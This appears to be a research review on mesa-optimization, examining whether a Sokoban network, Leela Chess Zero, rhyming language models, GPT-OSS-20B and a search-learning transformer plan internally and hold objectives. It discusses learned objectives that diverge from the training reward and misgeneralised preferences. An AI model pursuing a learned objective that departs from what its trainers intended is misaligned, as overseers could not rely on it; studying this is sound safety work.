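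To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels where the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could take a short or a long route to its target. They edited the memory so that it represented "never" on the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the other two layers, the targeted edits worked in 90% to 95% of the walking levels and 56% to 73% of the box levels.

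In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the 2025 paper. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the paper's main findings. They did best on the probing results but missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. This partially replicates the 2025 paper, although the agents' underlying models may have been trained on it.

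### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of another network with the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid the shape of the level. In 59 of these, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square represents a future move from that square. For example, if a box has to go down two squares and then right two, the box-down channel is high on the box's square and the square below it, and the box-right channel is high on the square where the path turns and the square after it.

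The network begins paths by raising these values next to boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, then lengthen the paths one square at a time. The forward kernel for "down" passes a high box-down value to the square below, and the backward kernel passes it to the square above, so a path can also grow back from a target. The kernels that make turns have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until a negative value from a wall or a target stops it.

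Negative values also get the network out of dead ends. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along it through the same kernels and weakens the direction chosen at the last junction, so another direction can take over. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at one such wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on paths from 512 levels that were collapsing beside a negative value. Making the value positive stopped the collapse 85.1% of the time in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and 48.9% of the time in channels for nearer moves, where negative values also have other functions.

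Two paths may leave the same square in different directions. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, so a small difference in activation grows until only one direction remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one soon suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels are not part of this mutual inhibition, which lets the network store a later push across a square that another box must cross first.

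The network then turns the box's path into moves for the player. For example, it copies "box goes down" to the square above the box, where the player must stand to push. It then extracts the direction that applies at the player's current square. Overwriting the channels that hold this next action changed the move as intended about 99% of the time. Overwriting the box-path channels worked 86.3% of the time. Overwriting the channels for the player's own path worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

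Erasing the information the path channels carry from one step to the next lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, developed similar channels and kernels.

### More time and a longer reach

Like MesaNet, this network can run for longer without changing its weights. Showing it the first position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues held their network still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and their probes predicted its later behaviour better over those ticks. In copies saved early in training, they found that the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared together with the plans that the probes could read. Better prediction shows that a plan is settling into what the network will eventually do, and the higher solve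 rate is the evidence that extra time improves the plan.

Levels much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training revealed a limit. The values in the path channels faded as a path got longer, and plans died out after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed on anything larger than 15 by 15. This is what one would expect of a system with the right objective and a weak search. (Larger factors could make the plans unstable.)

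### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. They cite its planning and a learned value function that differs from the training reward. That reward is 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The values in the path channels don't reflect a path's length, though the step penalty should make longer paths worth less. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one normally connects first.

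They confirmed this by starting the network with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network chose the 13-square path, although the six extra pushes reduced the reward by 0.6. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

The selection rule is therefore close to satisficing, with the network usually taking the first path that connects. Short paths tend to connect first, so the network can favour them without having a preference for short paths. In ordinary levels, its behaviour fits either a search for any path to a target or a search for a short one. The mechanism supports the first description, since nothing in the path channels records length.

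It is less clear that the network represents an objective explicitly, as the 2019 definition requires. The same values record where a path goes, how promising it is and which path is winning. Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate scoring function that could take a finished path and return a number, so we can't check how the network would score a path it never built. Their account also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

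### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass, and it plays well even without the tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*) asked whether the network considers future moves within that pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

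For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing its activations at one square at a time with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

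Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In the puzzles where this link mattered most, cutting it did more damage than cutting all 4,095 of the head's other links. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the network too, though the seventh seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead. When Cruz disrupted the squares for one line of play, the network often switched to an alternative line, which suggests that it represents more than one candidate. The mechanism depends on the type of position. The attention unit in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to. Other units matter when all three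 moves land on the same square, and in some positions no single unit stands out.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that it fails. They worked out which move the network would make if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. For example, the third move's square had a large effect on the output, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

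The late layers favour safe play. In 87.3% of the failures, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues calculated a change to the activations that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Applying it in layer 13 corrected 71.7% of the failures. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

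The safe move could be a mistake, or safety could be part of the network's objective. The network has a second output, which predicts the result of the game. In 97% of the failures, this prediction was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network therefore selects badly if its objective is the predicted result, but it may be selecting well if its objective includes safety as well as winning.

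The general softmax formula, in which a prior weight multiplies exp(βg), can describe the conflict. Suppose look-ahead gives a sacrifice a score 2 points higher than a quiet move, but the sacrifice has a twentieth of the quiet move's prior weight. With β = 1, the network picks the sacrifice about 27% of the time. The preference for safety is then part of the prior and is weighed against the look-ahead scores. This is one possible description, since Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements the preference.

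The network was trained to match the results of a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles the network failed, and on average it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits. The training objective would therefore have favoured the correct move had these positions come up in training. The preference for safety probably suits ordinary games and carries over to positions where it fails. Because the network fails on puzzles that the search solves, a network that imitates a search need not misgeneralise as the search would.

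### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic researchers looked for planning in a couplet written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose first line ends with "grab it" and second with "starving rabbit". They found that features (patterns of activation that represent a concept) for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write the line word by word, without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected a word of their own choice, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

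Other models give more mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes simpler ways to steer a model towards a different rhyme and finds that they work across many models. But steering a rhyme doesn't show that the model had already chosen a word. It might just use the end of the first line when it reaches the rhyming word.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Replacing those activations in Gemma-3-27B with ones from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Five attention heads in that model carry most of the rhyme information to the line break. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect, and the model kept relying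 on the last word of the first line.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if one representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet it in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" will follow. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones rarely plan far ahead.

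These experiments clearly identify only one part of the equation, the candidate words. An objective would have to score each word by weighing how well it rhymes against how much sense the line makes, and none of the experiments isolates such a score. A model could use association to recall a word that rhymes and fits the topic, without comparing alternatives.

### A language model in a grid world

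*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model saw a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze without loops. They generated ten random grids for each combination, ran the model ten times on each grid, and counted how many moves lay on a shortest path.

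| Grid size | Optimal moves | Wall density | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a door blocked its way, the model fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. We could describe the detours as either a second objective or a habit that competes with the objective in the prompt, and the behaviour doesn't show which description is correct.

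They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal representation of the grid. Before the model reasoned, a probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly and placed the player and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. After reasoning, accuracy on the squares fell to 60%, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, however, the probe did better before reasoning. It got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

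The model may make some of its bad moves because it represents the grid incorrectly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This is some evidence that the errors are in the model's beliefs, and so in g, rather than in the selection rule. But many squares have two optimal moves out of four, so part of the agreement is probably chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall: 87% were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed one.

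Interventions gave little evidence linking these representations to behaviour. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by replacing activations in all layers at once. The study therefore shows what information the model has, but not how it generates or compares routes.

### A proof that a transformer can learn to search

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a small transformer depth-first search. The transformer explores a tree without being given its layout. Every junction has k branches, and one endpoint is the goal. At each step, its input identifies the junction or endpoint it has reached and marks it as the goal, a dead end or neither. The transformer can then go down a branch or back up. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise,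 and an illegal move, such as trying the same branch twice, ends the attempt.

Depth-first search follows a branch to its end, backs up to the last junction with an untried branch, and continues from there. The transformer does this with two attention units. The first retrieves the branches the transformer has already tried at the current junction and lowers their scores. The second raises the score for going up at a dead end and lowers it at a junction. Once all the branches at a junction have low scores, going up still has the highest score, so the transformer goes back up.

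The transformer starts with zero weights and first trains on trees with one level of branches. It learns to leave dead ends and avoid repetition, but on trees with l levels and k branches at every junction, its success rate is at most of the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹. It then trains on trees with two levels, and only the weights that lower the scores of tried branches may change. After this second stage, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on any such tree up to a depth L fixed in advance.

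The proof assumes exact gradients, this two-stage curriculum, goals that are equally likely on every branch, and a simplified transformer with most of its attention weights fixed at zero. The bound on training time grows as kᴸ. If some branches are more likely to lead to the goal, the most efficient strategy tries those first. Yang and colleagues prove that the transformer can represent this strategy, but they show only by experiment that training finds it.

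This search takes place in the environment. The transformer visits endpoints one after another, as a controller would, and never compares them internally. Training approaches a construction in which the weights attached to the "goal" label are all zero. The transformer doesn't need them, because the environment ends the attempt when the transformer reaches the goal. It has learned to search without representing its goal, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense.

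### Search or a mixture of heuristics

The table fills in the exact equation for each system.

| System | Candidates | Objective | Selection rule | Output map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Found: partial paths | Partly found, but mixed with the paths | Found: the strongest direction suppresses the others | Found: path to next move |
| Leela's network | Partly found: future moves in a few lines | Assumed: winning | Not found, though late layers favour safe moves | Partly found: a link from a later move to the first |
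| Rhyming models | Found in some models: possible last words | Assumed: rhyme and sense | Not found | Partly found: the chosen word shapes the line |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Assumed: routes | Assumed: reaching the goal quickly | Not found | Not found |
| Tree-searching transformer | Known: untried branches | In the environment | Known: any untried branch, otherwise up | Known: the choice is itself the move |

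*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted a messy stack of heuristics with some elements of search, and Leela's network fits that description. Its look-ahead has a limited depth and uses different parts of the network for different kinds of position, and a general preference for safe moves can override it. The Sokoban network is closer to a real search algorithm than the post predicted. The same few kernels extend paths and back out of dead ends, and with a small adjustment they work on much larger levels. The network runs its layers repeatedly, so the argument that a single pass is too short for search doesn't apply to it. But recurrence may not be essential, because Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

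None of these studies located an objective and swapped it for another while leaving the search unchanged. Bush and colleagues changed the network's plans directly. Moving a Sokoban target changes the input, much as new examples do in regression, and the network still tries to put boxes on targets. A user can give GPT-OSS-20B a new goal in words, but nobody has isolated the part of the model that turns those words into a score for routes. Steering Leela's network comes closest, but it reduced the weight of an existing preference for safety, and the researchers don't know whether it left the look-ahead unchanged.

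The Sokoban network looks like the best place to try a real swap of goals, because the weights that start paths at targets are separate from the kernels that extend the paths. An experimenter could edit the weights that detect targets, leave the kernels unchanged, and see whether the network plans equally well towards another kind of square. The edit would also have to change where paths stop, since targets end paths as well as attract them.
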